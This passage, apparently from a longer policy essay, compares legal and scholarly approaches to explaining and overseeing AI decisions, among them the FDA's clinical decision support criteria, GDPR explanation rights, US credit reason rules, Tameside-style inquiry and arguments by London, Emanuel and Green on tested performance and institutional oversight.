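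Rudin proposes that nobody should use a black box for a high-stakes decision if a readable model performs as well. A milder version would require companies that sell black boxes to report how accurate a readable model would be, so that buyers can see how much accuracy, if any, the black box adds.

Her best evidence comes from tables of data, but the insurer's agent reads scanned letters and doctors' notes. A developer could have a language model extract the number of weeks of physiotherapy and a visible rule compare it with six, so that the doctor could check the one figure on which the refusal depends. The doctor still couldn't see how the model read the scanned documents, and the error in her patient's case occurred at that step. But she could doubt a zero in a column headed "weeks of physiotherapy" much more easily than a fluent half-page summary.

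### The fourth criterion

American medical-device law contains the clearest legal form of the argument. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts clinical decision support software from regulation as a medical device if it meets four criteria. The software may not analyse medical images or signals from tests and monitors, it must work with medical information, and it must support or give recommendations to a health professional. Fourth, the developer must intend the professional to be able to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that she does not rely primarily on the software.

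Software that fails the test is still lawful, but it counts as a device, so the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can oversee it and in many cases require evidence before sale. For software that passes, Congress in effect let a professional's ability to check the reasoning replace a regulator's check of the product.

The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) sets out how the agency interprets the criteria. The FDA issued this guidance on 6 January 2026 and reissued it on 29 January with a small correction. It does not bind developers, who may satisfy the fourth criterion in another way, but it recommends that they disclose:

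- what the software is for, who should use it and for which patients;
- what information it needs, how staff should obtain it and how good the data must be;
- in plain language, how the developer built and tested the algorithm, including the general method, the data and the results of clinical studies;
- the relevant facts about the individual patient, and what is unknown, such as missing or corrupted data.

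The FDA expects a plain-language account of the underlying sources "regardless of the complexity of the software", even if the software is proprietary, but developers do not have to publish the model. They should put the information that matters most to the decision first, so that the professional is not overwhelmed by detail.

The agency's examples show how demanding this is. In one, software suggests follow-up options after a mammogram. Its developer trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites, and the doctor has plenty of time to think. The software still fails the fourth criterion because the doctor cannot find out exactly what information it takes from the record, whether the developer tested it on independent data that resemble her patients, or which variables influenced the recommendation. A tool that ranks depression treatments also fails, although its inputs are clear, because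 it does not give the doctor the full reports of the studies behind the ranking or identify the studies that best match her patient.

A tool that lists treatments for end-stage kidney disease meets the FDA's criteria. It shows how the patient's details match a named practice guideline and flags any expected information missing from the record. Such a flag might have prompted the insurer's doctor to look for the physiotherapy letter, though the FDA's criteria concern diagnosis and treatment, not insurers' payment decisions.

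### What the FDA relaxed

Developers had complained that the FDA's 2022 guidance made them offer a list of options even when only one made clinical sense. The agency now says it will not enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. It treats some risk scores the same way, including one for a patient's risk of a future cardiovascular event.

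Two law firms read this change differently. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) says that software that gives a single recommendation can now fall outside device regulation. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) says that the FDA kept its interpretation of the statute and only chose not to enforce it. The guidance's wording supports Covington, so developers are relying on a policy that the agency could reverse without a new law. The FDA also has not defined "clinically appropriate".

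The change makes the fourth criterion more important. A doctor shown three options has to choose among them, but she can accept a single recommendation with one click, and the disclosed reasons are then the main thing that might make her hesitate.

The FDA did not relax its position on urgent decisions. It says software for a critical, time-sensitive decision cannot meet the fourth criterion, because the professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis of the recommendation. Software that sorts patients with chronic low back pain into conservative treatment or referral to a spine surgeon can avoid enforcement. Software that does the same for patients with acute back pain after an accident is a device, and an alarm for sepsis or stroke is too. The 2022 guidance dealt with urgency under the third criterion, which concerns the kind of recommendation. Covington notes that moving it to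 the fourth leaves the FDA's overall approach unchanged.

The FDA's reasoning rests partly on automation bias, which it says increases in urgent situations. Cooley objects that doctors make urgent decisions all the time, and that the FDA's only citation for automation bias is a 2004 article from an aerospace institute. The article's age is a weak objection, since a doctor with thirty seconds clearly cannot read a validation study. The more serious problem is deciding which situations count as urgent. According to Cooley, the FDA regards a response within 24 hours, for example, as immediate, but many doctors could check a guideline in far less time. Covington says the FDA has still not explained when a decision becomes time-critical.

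Covington also notes that the FDA does not explain how newer products, such as chatbots for clinicians, could meet the criteria. Developers of such products will find it especially hard to meet the FDA's condition that recommendations rest on "well-understood and accepted sources", such as clinical guidelines and peer-reviewed studies. A chatbot can cite a guideline, but its developer would have to show that the recommendation is based on it.

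### Explanations for the person refused

The fourth criterion protects the professional's judgement, while European data protection law gives the person affected a right to information about how the decision was made. A mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit assessment firm, had given her a poor automated rating. A court there found in 2019 that the firm had breached the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) by not giving her "meaningful information about the logic involved". The firm had told her that it gave certain socio-demographic data equal weight. It had also given her a score suggesting very good credit, which was hard to reconcile with the refusal.

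When she tried to enforce the ruling, a court in Vienna asked the Court of Justice of the European Union what the firm had to tell her. The Vienna court's expert had recommended disclosing the formula, the value the firm gave her for each factor, and a list of other scores for comparison. According to the Court of Justice's press release on its judgment in case C-203/22, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the firm must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that she can understand which of her data it used and how. Disclosing only the algorithm would not be concise or intelligible enough. The Court of Justice suggested telling people how far different data would have changed the result. For instance, the firm might say that she would have got the contract if she had lived at her address for another year.

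Firms cannot avoid this duty just by invoking trade secrets. They must give the information they want to protect to a data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. An Austrian law that generally denied access in such cases was incompatible with the GDPR, and heise online's *ECJ*, a German news report on the judgment, says that Austria will have to repeal or amend it. Confidential disclosure also lets the authority or court check whether the explanation is true, which the Austrian customer had good reason to doubt.

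This right applies only if the decision counts as automated under the GDPR, which broadly means that a machine made it without real human involvement. A firm that adds a conscientious reviewer may therefore owe the customer less of an explanation. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act partly fills this gap. It covers decisions that an organisation bases on output from most of the high-risk systems in the Act's Annex III, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person and she considers that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it. Annex III includes credit scoring and health insurance pricing, but not private insurers' handling of claims, so Article 86 would probably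 not help the patient with the slipped disc if she lived in Europe.

### Reasons for refusing credit

American lenders have had to give reasons since the 1970s. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that refuses credit must give the applicant the specific principal reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. The lender cannot simply say that she failed to reach the required score. But the official commentary allows a lender to write "length of residence" without explaining how or why this counted against her.

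A lender that uses a complex model may not itself know why an applicant was refused. When the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator, announced a circular on this in May 2022, it said that lenders must give specific reasons even when they rely on complex algorithms (CFPB, 2022). The law firm Greenberg Traurig explains that this included models so opaque that the lender could not accurately identify why it had refused someone. In practice, a lender that could not extract the true reasons could not lawfully use the model to refuse credit. In a later circular, the CFPB (2023) told lenders not to tick a reason on its sample form if that reason does not fit the case.

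Neither circular is in effect. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* page lists both among dozens of documents withdrawn on 12 May 2025. PYMNTS's *CFPB Halts Enforcement of 67 Guidance Documents Pending Review* quotes the acting director, Russell Vought, as saying that the withdrawal is "not necessarily final", but that the agency should not enforce or rely on the documents while it reviews them.

The duty to give specific reasons comes from the statute and Regulation B, so it survives the withdrawal, and a refused applicant can still sue. But there is no longer an official statement that using an opaque model does not excuse a lender from this duty, and the regulator is less likely to insist on it. A court could still reach the same conclusion, since the regulation contains no exception for lenders that do not understand their own models.

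### Huq's middle position

An official might be able to judge a recommendation without seeing the system's reasoning if she knows enough about the system. Huq (2026), in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, a UK Constitutional Law Association blog post, finds a basis for this in a half-century-old English case.

Huq is concerned about a gap similar to the one in the GDPR. Since February 2026, people in the UK who are subject to significant decisions made solely by automated means have had rights to information, human intervention and a chance to contest the result. Those rights do not apply if an official was meaningfully involved, even if AI strongly influenced the outcome. Huq argues that the common law still requires the official to have a sufficient basis for relying on the AI.

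In *Secretary of State for Education and Science v Tameside Metropolitan Borough Council* (1976), a newly elected council wanted to keep its grammar schools, which meant selecting pupils quickly while teachers threatened not to cooperate. The education secretary thought this unreasonable and ordered the council to carry out its predecessor's plan for comprehensive schools. Lord Diplock asked whether the education secretary had asked himself the right question and taken reasonable steps to get the information he needed to answer it. The right question was whether the difficulties made it unreasonable for the council to go ahead, and the education secretary had never found out whether the council could manage a reasonably satisfactory selection without the teachers.

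Huq argues that when AI materially influences a decision, reasonable inquiry must include whether the system is suitable and reliable. How much inquiry is needed depends on the statute and on how heavily the official relies on the system.

English councils owe their main housing duty only to certain groups, including people who are vulnerable because of old age, illness or disability. The legal test for vulnerability is whether the applicant would be significantly more vulnerable than an ordinary person who became homeless. Suppose a council buys a tool that predicts how likely an applicant is to be sleeping rough in six months. It might score a healthy young man with no friends nearby far above a frail woman staying on her sister's sofa, although she has the stronger legal claim. However accurate the tool is, a housing officer who treats its score as the answer is judging the risk of rough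 sleeping instead of vulnerability.

Suppose the tool does assess vulnerability, but in tests it missed one in five applicants who were vulnerable because of mental illness. An officer who knows this will look for medical evidence before refusing such an applicant. An officer who never asked about the tool's errors may not have taken reasonable steps to inform herself. She could learn what the tool assesses and how often it errs from its documentation and test results, without following its calculations.

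The courts do not enforce this duty strictly. In *Plantagenet Alliance* (2014), a dispute over the reburial of Richard III, the High Court said that it is mainly for the public authority to decide what inquiries to make. Judges intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought it had the information it needed. Paul Craig, who wrote a leading textbook on administrative law, doubts that this standard is demanding enough for AI and suggests closer review where important rights are at risk. Huq thinks the existing standard is adequate, because once an authority relies heavily on a system, the system's reliability may become central to whether a decision is rational. His approach requires no new legal test, but it gives judges a lot of discretion, and an authority that made a few sensible inquiries would probably survive a challenge.

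Reviewers may also need to examine the inputs. In *AI in local decision-making*, the law firm Browne Jacobson warns councils that they may struggle to defend a decision if they cannot explain the source, relevance or quality of its key inputs.

### What each rule makes visible

The rules differ in who receives information and in whether they cover the individual case, the system in general or the model itself.

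| Rule or proposal | Who receives the information | Reasons for the case | Facts about the system | The model itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA's fourth criterion | The professional | Yes | Yes, including data and test results | No |
| GDPR after C-203/22 | The person affected | Yes | The procedure and principles applied | No, but an authority or court may see protected details |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The person affected | Yes, the main elements | Its role in the decision | No |
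| US credit law | The applicant | Yes, the principal reasons | No | No |
| *Tameside*, as Huq applies it | The official, who must seek it | Not necessarily | Yes, suitability and reliability | Not necessarily |
| Rudin's proposal | Anyone who uses or challenges the model | Yes | Accuracy, compared with other models | Yes |

Only Rudin would routinely let the people who use the model and the people it affects see how it works. For the patient with the slipped disc, the reasons given in her own case matter most, because no statistic about the agent's reliability would reveal that a letter was missing from her history. But if the agent refused older patients too often, reasons for individual cases might never expose it, since each refusal could come with a specific and accurate reason.

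## The view that tested performance matters more than explanation or individual review

A regulator could test whether an insurer's AI agent refuses older patients too often by running it on several thousand past claims, without anyone having to understand how it works. People who put most weight on such tests say that a professional may rely on a black box if trials show that it works. Many also say that where AI alone decides better than people do, individual reviewers should override it less, and in some tasks not at all.

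A doctor can accept black-box AI, which doesn't explain its recommendations, and still want to make the final decision about every patient. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (2025), a review of the debate, comes close to this position. It finds the arguments against autonomous black boxes compelling, but not the arguments for rejecting every medical AI system that lacks explanations. A town council could do the reverse by having a computer award parking permits using a simple, published points formula. Every applicant could follow the reasoning, but no official would review each case.

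### London's argument from medicine

Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in 2019 that medical AI should be judged the way doctors judge drugs such as aspirin and lithium, by whether careful testing shows that it works. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for decades, and its mechanism is still uncertain.

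He contrasts medicine with engineering. Engineers know nearly all the causes that determine whether an arch will bear a load, so their explanation of why it will is good evidence that it will stand. Medical knowledge is much less complete. About nine in ten drugs that enter development are never approved for any use, though researchers usually had a theory of why they should work. Plausible theories have also hurt patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to less aggressive breast operations because they believed that removing more tissue made the cancer less likely to return, but clinical trials showed that they were wrong.

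Doctors' judgement is often opaque too. A doctor who adjusts a treatment for an elderly patient with three other illnesses may be unable to say exactly what she relied on, and the reasons she gives afterwards may not be the ones she acted on. Testers can at least run software on thousands of cases and count its errors. London calls it "a lethal prejudice" to have a blanket preference for simpler models without assurance that patients gain something in return for the lost accuracy.

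His conditions are strict. Hospitals should use a system only for the task for which it has been validated. Before that, developers should test it on several datasets to find out where it fails, and trials should compare it with standard care on outcomes that matter to patients. Auditing should continue after deployment, which matters more for software than for aspirin because a new scanner or records form can change a model's inputs.

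London and Rudin disagree less than their language suggests. Rudin would ban a black box only where a readable model performs as well, and London objects only to giving up accuracy. They do disagree about the value of readability. Rudin thinks people need it to find and contest errors, while London worries that a doctor who can read a model will mistake its correlations for causes.

### How the FDA authorises opaque devices

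Software whose reasoning a doctor cannot check does not qualify for the decision-support exemption, so the FDA can regulate it as a device and assess its performance. In 2018, the agency authorised IDx-DR, the first fully autonomous AI diagnostic system in any field of medicine. It examines retinal photographs for damage caused by diabetes, and a clinic can act on the result without an eye specialist reading the image. In its main trial, it detected 87.4% of patients with the disease and correctly cleared 89.5% of those without it.

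The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), a draft guidance, acknowledges that many models are opaque to their users and rely on correlations that may not match any biological mechanism. The agency does not propose to keep such models off the market. It asks developers for:

- a description of the model detailed enough for a competent AI practitioner to build an equivalent;
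- results on independent test data that the model's developers have not seen, with the criteria for success fixed in advance;
- separate results by sex, age, race, ethnicity, clinical site and equipment;
- tests that match the device's role, which may mean the software's accuracy on its own if it works autonomously, or a comparison of clinicians with and without it if it assists them.

The regulator may therefore learn a good deal about a model that is a black box to the doctor.

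This evidence is often weaker than London wants. Many devices reach the market through the 510(k) process, which requires the developer to show that a product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The older product need not use AI, provided the new one raises no different questions of safety and effectiveness. Depending on the device, the evidence may come from laboratory tests or archived data instead of a patient trial. When results are reported separately by group, the groups can also be too small for firm conclusions, unless the developer makes a specific claim about one of them.

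Monitoring after sale is also patchy. The FDA warns that a device's performance may degrade as patients or input data change, and that users may be less likely to notice when the process is highly automated. Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions, but the agency generally does not require a performance monitoring plan from developers who use the 510(k) process. It can require one for a new type of device that has no equivalent on the market, or make one a condition of premarket approval, the process for the riskiest devices. Malek reports in *FDA Seeks Input on Real-World Performance of AI-Enabled Medical Devices* that the agency was still asking the public in September 2025 how to measure AI devices' performance in real use. The guidance is still a draft, though Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that finalising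 it is a top priority for the coming fiscal year.

Generative AI is harder to test because users can ask it almost anything. In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper that suggests assessing such devices somewhat as medicine assesses doctors, with a broad examination followed by evidence from clinical settings. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) lists five kinds of clinical evidence in rising order of rigour:

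1. tests on past patients' data;
2. "shadow" use, in which the system runs alongside ordinary care but clinicians do not see its output;
3. consultations with trained actors;
4. clinicians' assessments of its output in real cases;
5. a prospective study, which follows patients from the start.

Some devices might not need a prospective study. The agency also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before sale if monitoring afterwards is closer. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps developers through FDA review, strongly favours this, because a study before sale tests only one version of software that will keep changing. That is a fair point, but the first patients would bear the extra uncertainty, and London wanted trials before deployment. The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* states that it is not even draft guidance and does not address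 whether the agency has legal authority to adopt these ideas.

### Emanuel's argument against correcting a better system

London's argument leaves the doctor in charge, as she is when she prescribes lithium. Emanuel, Baker-Butler and colleagues (2026) go further. Their essay in the medical journal JAMA, *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, argues that a doctor who changes a better system's recommendations will probably make them worse. Ezekiel Emanuel is a bioethicist and former White House adviser on health policy. Two of his co-authors have a financial interest in the question. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, an online primary care company, and his father, Vinod, has invested in Curai and OpenAI.

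The essay names five tasks at which generative AI already equals or beats licensed doctors: getting relevant information from patients, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment that follows guidelines, and managing chronic diseases. The authors expect autonomous AI to be ready for "some, maybe many" clinical workflows by 2030, but they do not say it is ready to do all five tasks alone today. They made this forecast after Utah had begun piloting AI prescription renewals. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) describes several of the studies the essay cites.

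| Task | Test | AI | Doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eliciting patients' complaints | Physicians rated 159 simulated consultations | 97% favourable | 50% favourable |
| Diagnosis | Correct diagnosis listed first in complex cases | 60% of 377 cases | 15.9% of a 302-case subset |
| Choosing tests | 56 difficult cases, with a limit on spending | About four times as many correct diagnoses, at 19.1% lower cost | No access to colleagues, textbooks or the internet |
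| Managing diabetes | Randomised trial of insulin adjustment | Best dose after a median of 15 days | More than 56 days |

These studies compare AI with doctors, so they do not show what happens when doctors correct AI. For evidence on corrections, the essay relies on pooled experiments in which people lowered the accuracy of systems that outperformed them. It offers two explanations. The first is algorithm aversion, the tendency to distrust and override an algorithm even after learning that it is more accurate. This aversion appears in roughly three quarters of the studies on the subject and is strongest among highly trained experts. The second is that doctors lose skills they hand over to AI, as researchers have found among endoscopists who used it during colonoscopies.

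In *Ezekiel Emanuel*, an interview with Southwick (2026), Emanuel said that if AI is right 99.9% of the time, a doctor's correction is more likely to introduce an error than to fix one. At that error rate, and assuming all errors are equally serious, a doctor who catches half of the AI's errors still does net harm if she overturns more than about one in 2,000 of its correct recommendations.

Automation bias alone would not produce this result. A doctor who accepts every recommendation wastes her time but leaves the AI's accuracy unchanged. Accuracy falls only when she overrides recommendations that were correct, and how often she does that depends on her reasons for overriding. She will reject many correct recommendations if she acts on general distrust, but perhaps hardly any if she acts only when she finds a particular fact that the AI missed, such as a drug allergy or the physiotherapist's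 letter. Emanuel's evidence is therefore a better argument for narrowing the grounds for override than for abolishing override.

The American College of Physicians, by contrast, says AI "should be limited to a supportive role in clinical decision-making". Robert Wachter, a physician whose book the essay criticises, expects the best care to come from doctors aided by AI. In *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (2026), he agrees that AI will learn to build an accurate picture of a messy case, but thinks the essay neglects what doctors offer beyond diagnosing and choosing treatment. If he is right, patients will still want doctors, but this would not show that doctors should overrule a more accurate AI diagnosis.

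### Written cases and real patients

Most of the essay's evidence comes from simulations, as its authors acknowledge. Southwick quotes the cardiologist Eric Topol's objection that AI's superiority "remains unproven" in real-world medicine. In a written case, someone has already chosen the relevant facts, whereas real patients forget symptoms and their records arrive incomplete. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026), an article in *BMJ Digital Health & AI*, compares such studies with licensing examinations, which isolate complex reasoning but do not cover the breadth of practice. Some of the comparisons also handicapped the doctors by making them work without colleagues, textbooks or the internet, as few do in practice.

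Researchers have begun to use real patients in their tests. In a 2026 study in *Science*, which MedicalBrief summarises, a language model gave second opinions on randomly selected emergency patients at a large teaching hospital and outperformed the physicians. This answers part of Topol's objection, but the study does not show whether patients would recover faster if the hospital followed the model's opinions. The researchers called for prospective trials.

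Ranji, in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, gives a reason to insist on such trials. Hospitals have learned over decades that better scores on measurable steps, such as following guidelines, do not always mean healthier patients. He cites a randomised trial in Kenyan primary care clinics, where an AI tool improved clinicians' records of diagnoses and treatment plans but had no effect on how often treatment failed. Emanuel could reply that this counts against the hybrid he criticises, because the trial tested clinicians with AI support, but it still shows that better records may not lead to better outcomes for patients.

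Emanuel agrees that AI needs more testing in real care and says that unsettled regulation, liability and payment rules are holding it back. Testing accuracy through shadow use avoids much of this difficulty, since no patient's care depends on the AI. He also wants better data on how often doctors misdiagnose, without which nobody can say how accurate an AI must be to replace them.

### New populations and rare cases

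High average accuracy can hide poor accuracy for a small group. Suppose an AI diagnoses 1,000 patients. It is right for 98% of the 950 who have common conditions and 60% of the 50 who have rare ones, for a total of 961 correct diagnoses. A doctor who is right 94% of the time in both groups would get 940. The AI is more accurate overall, but a patient with a rare condition would be much safer with the doctor, who would diagnose 47 of those 50 correctly, compared with the AI's 30.

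If the hospital could send only those 50 patients to the doctor, the total would rise to 978. It could do this when the group can be identified in advance, for example by the patient's age or the make of the scanner. A rare disease is harder, because nobody may know the patient has it until after the diagnosis. This matters in practice because Emanuel and colleagues concede that in a few recent studies doctors matched or beat AI, including on cases with atypical features.

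London's answer is to restrict each system to the patients and tasks for which it has been shown to work, and to keep checking its performance. The restriction works well when a hospital's patients differ from those in the trial. Checking is harder once doctors stop reviewing individual outputs, because the hospital then needs another source of correct answers to compare them with. The FDA's discussion paper suggests that independent clinicians could review samples. But if the AI errs once in 1,000 cases, a sample of 1,000 will contain one error on average, and only two if the error rate doubles. To notice the change, the hospital would need a much larger sample or one concentrated on unusual patients.

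### What the test measures and what the law asks

An AI can also give an accurate answer to the wrong question. Researchers led by Rich Caruana found that a neural network rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. The prediction was correct, because hospitals usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care. Using it to decide who needed intensive care would have endangered those patients. Caruana's team preferred a less accurate but readable model, in which they could correct the weight given to asthma. London replies that the network correctly predicted who would die under standard care, and that hospitals should use it only for that purpose.

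In diagnosis, testers can usually close this gap because a biopsy or the later course of the illness often shows whether the patient had the disease. Legal disputes have no comparable check, so developers would probably score an AI arbitrator against past awards. An AI that matched 97% of them would be good at predicting arbitrators' decisions, including their mistakes, but the parties are entitled to a decision under their contract and the law. Such a test would be especially poorly suited to arguments that no past arbitrator had considered.

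Monitoring doesn't solve the problem, because some decisions make it impossible to observe what would have happened otherwise. A court learns whether a defendant it released on bail fails to appear, but never what a defendant it kept in jail would have done if released. An insurer likewise sees what happens after the operations it pays for, but seldom how patients would have fared with the operations it refused to cover.

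London's comparison with drugs also fails for legal decisions. Aspirin relieves pain whether or not anyone knows why, but the law usually requires a judge to consider each side's arguments and apply the right test, as well as reach a permissible result. The Quebec court annulled an arbitrator's award even though his conclusion on the time limit may well have been correct, whereas a correct cancer diagnosis stands even if the radiologist reached it badly. London defends opaque tools on the ground that doctors do not yet understand many of the causes they work with, but people wrote the rules of law and can be expected to explain how they apply.

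This contrast has exceptions. A well-tested system could reasonably handle a legal question with a checkable answer, such as whether a notice arrived within 90 days. Medicine includes questions that no accuracy test can settle, such as whether a patient should accept a risk of paralysis for the chance of less pain. The insurer's decision about the slipped disc involves both kinds of question. Testers can measure how reliably the agent finds records of physiotherapy, but they can't learn from those records whether it is fair to require six weeks of it before calling an operation necessary.

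### Reasons and appeals

A decision-maker may owe someone reasons even for a correct decision. What counts as an adequate reason depends on what that person needs it for. A patient considering lithium needs to know its likely benefits and risks, which her doctor can explain without knowing how the drug works. A patient whose insurer refuses to cover her operation needs the reasons in her own case, which the AI agent's success rate does not provide.

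Supporters of tested performance can answer that appeals meet this need with less work than reviewing every case. The system would decide, and a person would examine the file and give reasons whenever someone appealed. But insured patients rarely appeal refusals, and a patient whose tumour the AI missed doesn't know that she has anything to appeal. An institution could partly make up for this by checking a random sample of the cases that nobody appealed, which would also give a more accurate error rate than appeals do.

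Emanuel's argument seems weaker against human appeals, because an appeal often brings in new information. The person hearing the appeal could still overturn a correct decision. But if the patient with the slipped disc sends her physiotherapist's letter, the reviewer learns something the agent missed and has a much better reason to override it than a doctor who reads the same half-page summary and disagrees.

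## The view that oversight belongs with institutions rather than individual reviewers

Some scholars and regulators think that institutions, rather than individual reviewers, should do most of the oversight. An insurer, for example, can check a random sample of unappealed refusals and find faults that any one doctor sees too few cases to notice. Supporters of this view object that laws requiring a doctor or official to check every recommendation put too much of the burden on that person and too little on the organisation that chose the system. They would require the organisation to show, before anyone uses the system, that the system suits the decision and that the people assigned to oversee it can do so.

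### Green's argument

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveys 41 laws, bills, official guidelines and other documents about how people should oversee algorithms in government. Twenty restrict decisions that a machine makes alone. Fourteen stress that an official must keep the discretion to depart from the algorithm, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful", though none defines the word precisely.

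Green argues first that people cannot provide the oversight these documents call for. He cites experiments in which people accepted wrong recommendations and overrode correct ones, and he thinks the difficulty is inherent in the task. An agency usually adopts an algorithm because it predicts something better than the staff do, and then asks the same staff to check its predictions, which can be harder than making predictions themselves.

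Green's second argument is that the promise of human oversight makes flawed systems seem acceptable. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court worried about the accuracy and fairness of COMPAS, the tool for predicting reoffending that Rudin criticises. But it let judges consider COMPAS scores in sentencing, provided that they used their own discretion and the score did not determine the sentence. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that a score can improve sentencing only if it changes some sentences. He thinks that if the court did not trust COMPAS, it should have kept the scores away from judges until the tool improved.

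The promise of human oversight also protects the people who chose the system from blame. Detroit police arrested a Black man after a facial recognition system misidentified him. The police chief blamed sloppy investigative work, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

Green concludes that an agency that expects its staff to overrule a system often should improve the system or stop using it. This conclusion is awkward for anyone who measures oversight by the number of overrides. It is persuasive when the errors share a cause that a developer could fix. It is less persuasive when the decisive fact is specific to one case and never reached the software, such as something a claimant mentions only on the phone.

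### The burden of proof

Green would make the agency justify the system in two stages. In the first, it writes a report that answers these questions:

1. Is this a use of algorithms that society should rule out altogether? Green puts police facial recognition in this group, because he thinks a more accurate version would still be unjust.
2. How far does the decision depend on discretion, such as weighing conflicting goals in an unusual case?
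3. How trustworthy is the algorithm, given what is at stake? The agency needs rigorous tests of accuracy and fairness, and it must be open about the code, the training data and the development process.
4. If people will work with the algorithm, what evidence shows that they can oversee it and that their decisions improve?

Green would let a trustworthy algorithm decide largely alone when a decision needs little discretion, and he warns that too much human involvement could make such decisions worse. When a decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy, he would have only people decide. In the mixed cases he would also have people decide alone, unless experiments show that the algorithm helps them.

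For the fourth question, Green wants laboratory experiments, first with members of the public, because they are quick and cheap to run, and then with the professionals who would use the system. An insurer could give its own doctors several hundred old claims, plant errors in some of the agent's recommendations, and measure how many wrong refusals the doctors catch and how many correct ones they overturn. Those two rates determine whether review reduces errors. The doctors would probably do better in the experiment than in their ordinary work, since they would know that someone was checking and have less reason to hurry. But if they did badly even then, the insurer could hardly claim that their review protects patients. When Green wrote, he found no policy requiring such a test before an agency adopted a system.

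In the second stage, the agency publishes its report, and the public or an elected body decides whether it may go ahead. Green's model is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, which requires city departments to report on any surveillance technology they want and get the city council's approval at a public meeting. He designed the remedy for government. A private insurer has no council to answer to, so a regulator would have to fill that role, or the insurer would be approving its own report.

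### Twelve mistaken assumptions

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, publishes TechDispatch, a series of technology briefings that do not necessarily represent its policy. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a briefing in the series, lists twelve mistaken assumptions that organisations make, with an example for each.

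| Mistaken assumption | Example |
|---|---|
| The system will operate only in the conditions its designers expected | In 2016, a Tesla on autopilot failed to detect a white truck against a bright sky |
| It will hand unusual cases to a person | Babylon Health's symptom checker missed serious conditions, such as heart attacks |
| Automation does not influence human judgement | Radiologists read mammograms less accurately when an AI made wrong suggestions |
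| A decision is not automated if a person supervises it | Police in Durham, England, frequently followed a tool that rated suspects' risk of reoffending |
| Reviewers have the authority to decide | An advisory group to the British exams regulator Ofqual had no power to change its 2020 grading algorithm |
| People and machines work better together | Boeing 737 MAX pilots struggled to override an automatic control system before two fatal crashes |
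| Reviewers have the means to override | Polish job-centre advisers had heavy workloads and no clear guidelines on when to override a profiling tool |
| Transparency and explanations improve oversight | Clinicians chose antidepressants less accurately when simple explanations came with wrong advice |
| Oversight makes up for a system's flaws | Many doctors lacked the time or knowledge to challenge unsafe advice from IBM's Watson for Oncology |
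| Reviewers know what to do | Judges and police in the Basque Country often lacked training in a tool that scores the risk of partner violence |
| Reviewers are able to do it | The safety driver of an Uber test car was watching a show on her phone when the car killed a pedestrian in 2018 |
| Reviewers intend to protect the people affected | Managers of Australia's Robodebt scheme set targets that rewarded staff for the number of debt notices, not their accuracy |

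Some of these examples differ greatly from professional decisions, and Australia's Robodebt matched income records without AI. The Polish and Australian cases are the most useful because in both the employer had undermined the reviewers. Polish advisers could formally move a jobseeker to a different category of support, but some local managers discouraged or forbade this because they feared scrutiny from their own superiors. The staff who processed Robodebt's notices could have stopped wrong ones, but their managers wanted a high volume processed.

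TechDispatch also describes an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending. Some received recommendations from a system designed to reduce bias, and others from one that was not. The participants were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness. Training such reviewers to spot errors would not help much if the employer's goals produce the unfairness.

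These cases support moving responsibility up to the organisation, but they also show why organisations cannot oversee themselves, since the managers in Poland and Australia represented the institution. The briefing therefore recommends regular external audits and, citing Green, public evaluation and approval before deployment. It also adopts six principles for "institutionalised distrust" that Johann Laux proposed before he and Baum wrote about gates and switches. Organisations would justify each system in writing, limit or rotate the terms of those who supervise it, involve more than one person in supervisory decisions, keep each body's mandate narrow, be accountable in court, and disclose how the oversight works and how well it performed in tests. Unlike Green's, most of the briefing's recommendations aim to help reviewers do their job by giving them enough time, training and freedom from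 reprisals.

### Humanwashing

Companies have a reason to advertise human oversight whether or not it works. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) coined the title *Humanwashing* by analogy with greenwashing, which means making a product sound better for the environment than it is. A company humanwashes a system when it uses phrases such as "human in the loop" to present the system in the best light without disclosing its possible downsides. European data protection law adds an incentive, because some rights apply only to decisions that a machine makes alone.

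They also think "loop" is the wrong word. In robotics, sensors send information to a controller, which sends instructions back to the machine, and a person can be part of that circuit. A loan decision has no such circuit, since the information comes from many sources and the outcome goes to the applicant. The everyday meaning of the phrase adds to the confusion, because someone kept "in the loop" receives information but normally doesn't have to act on it.

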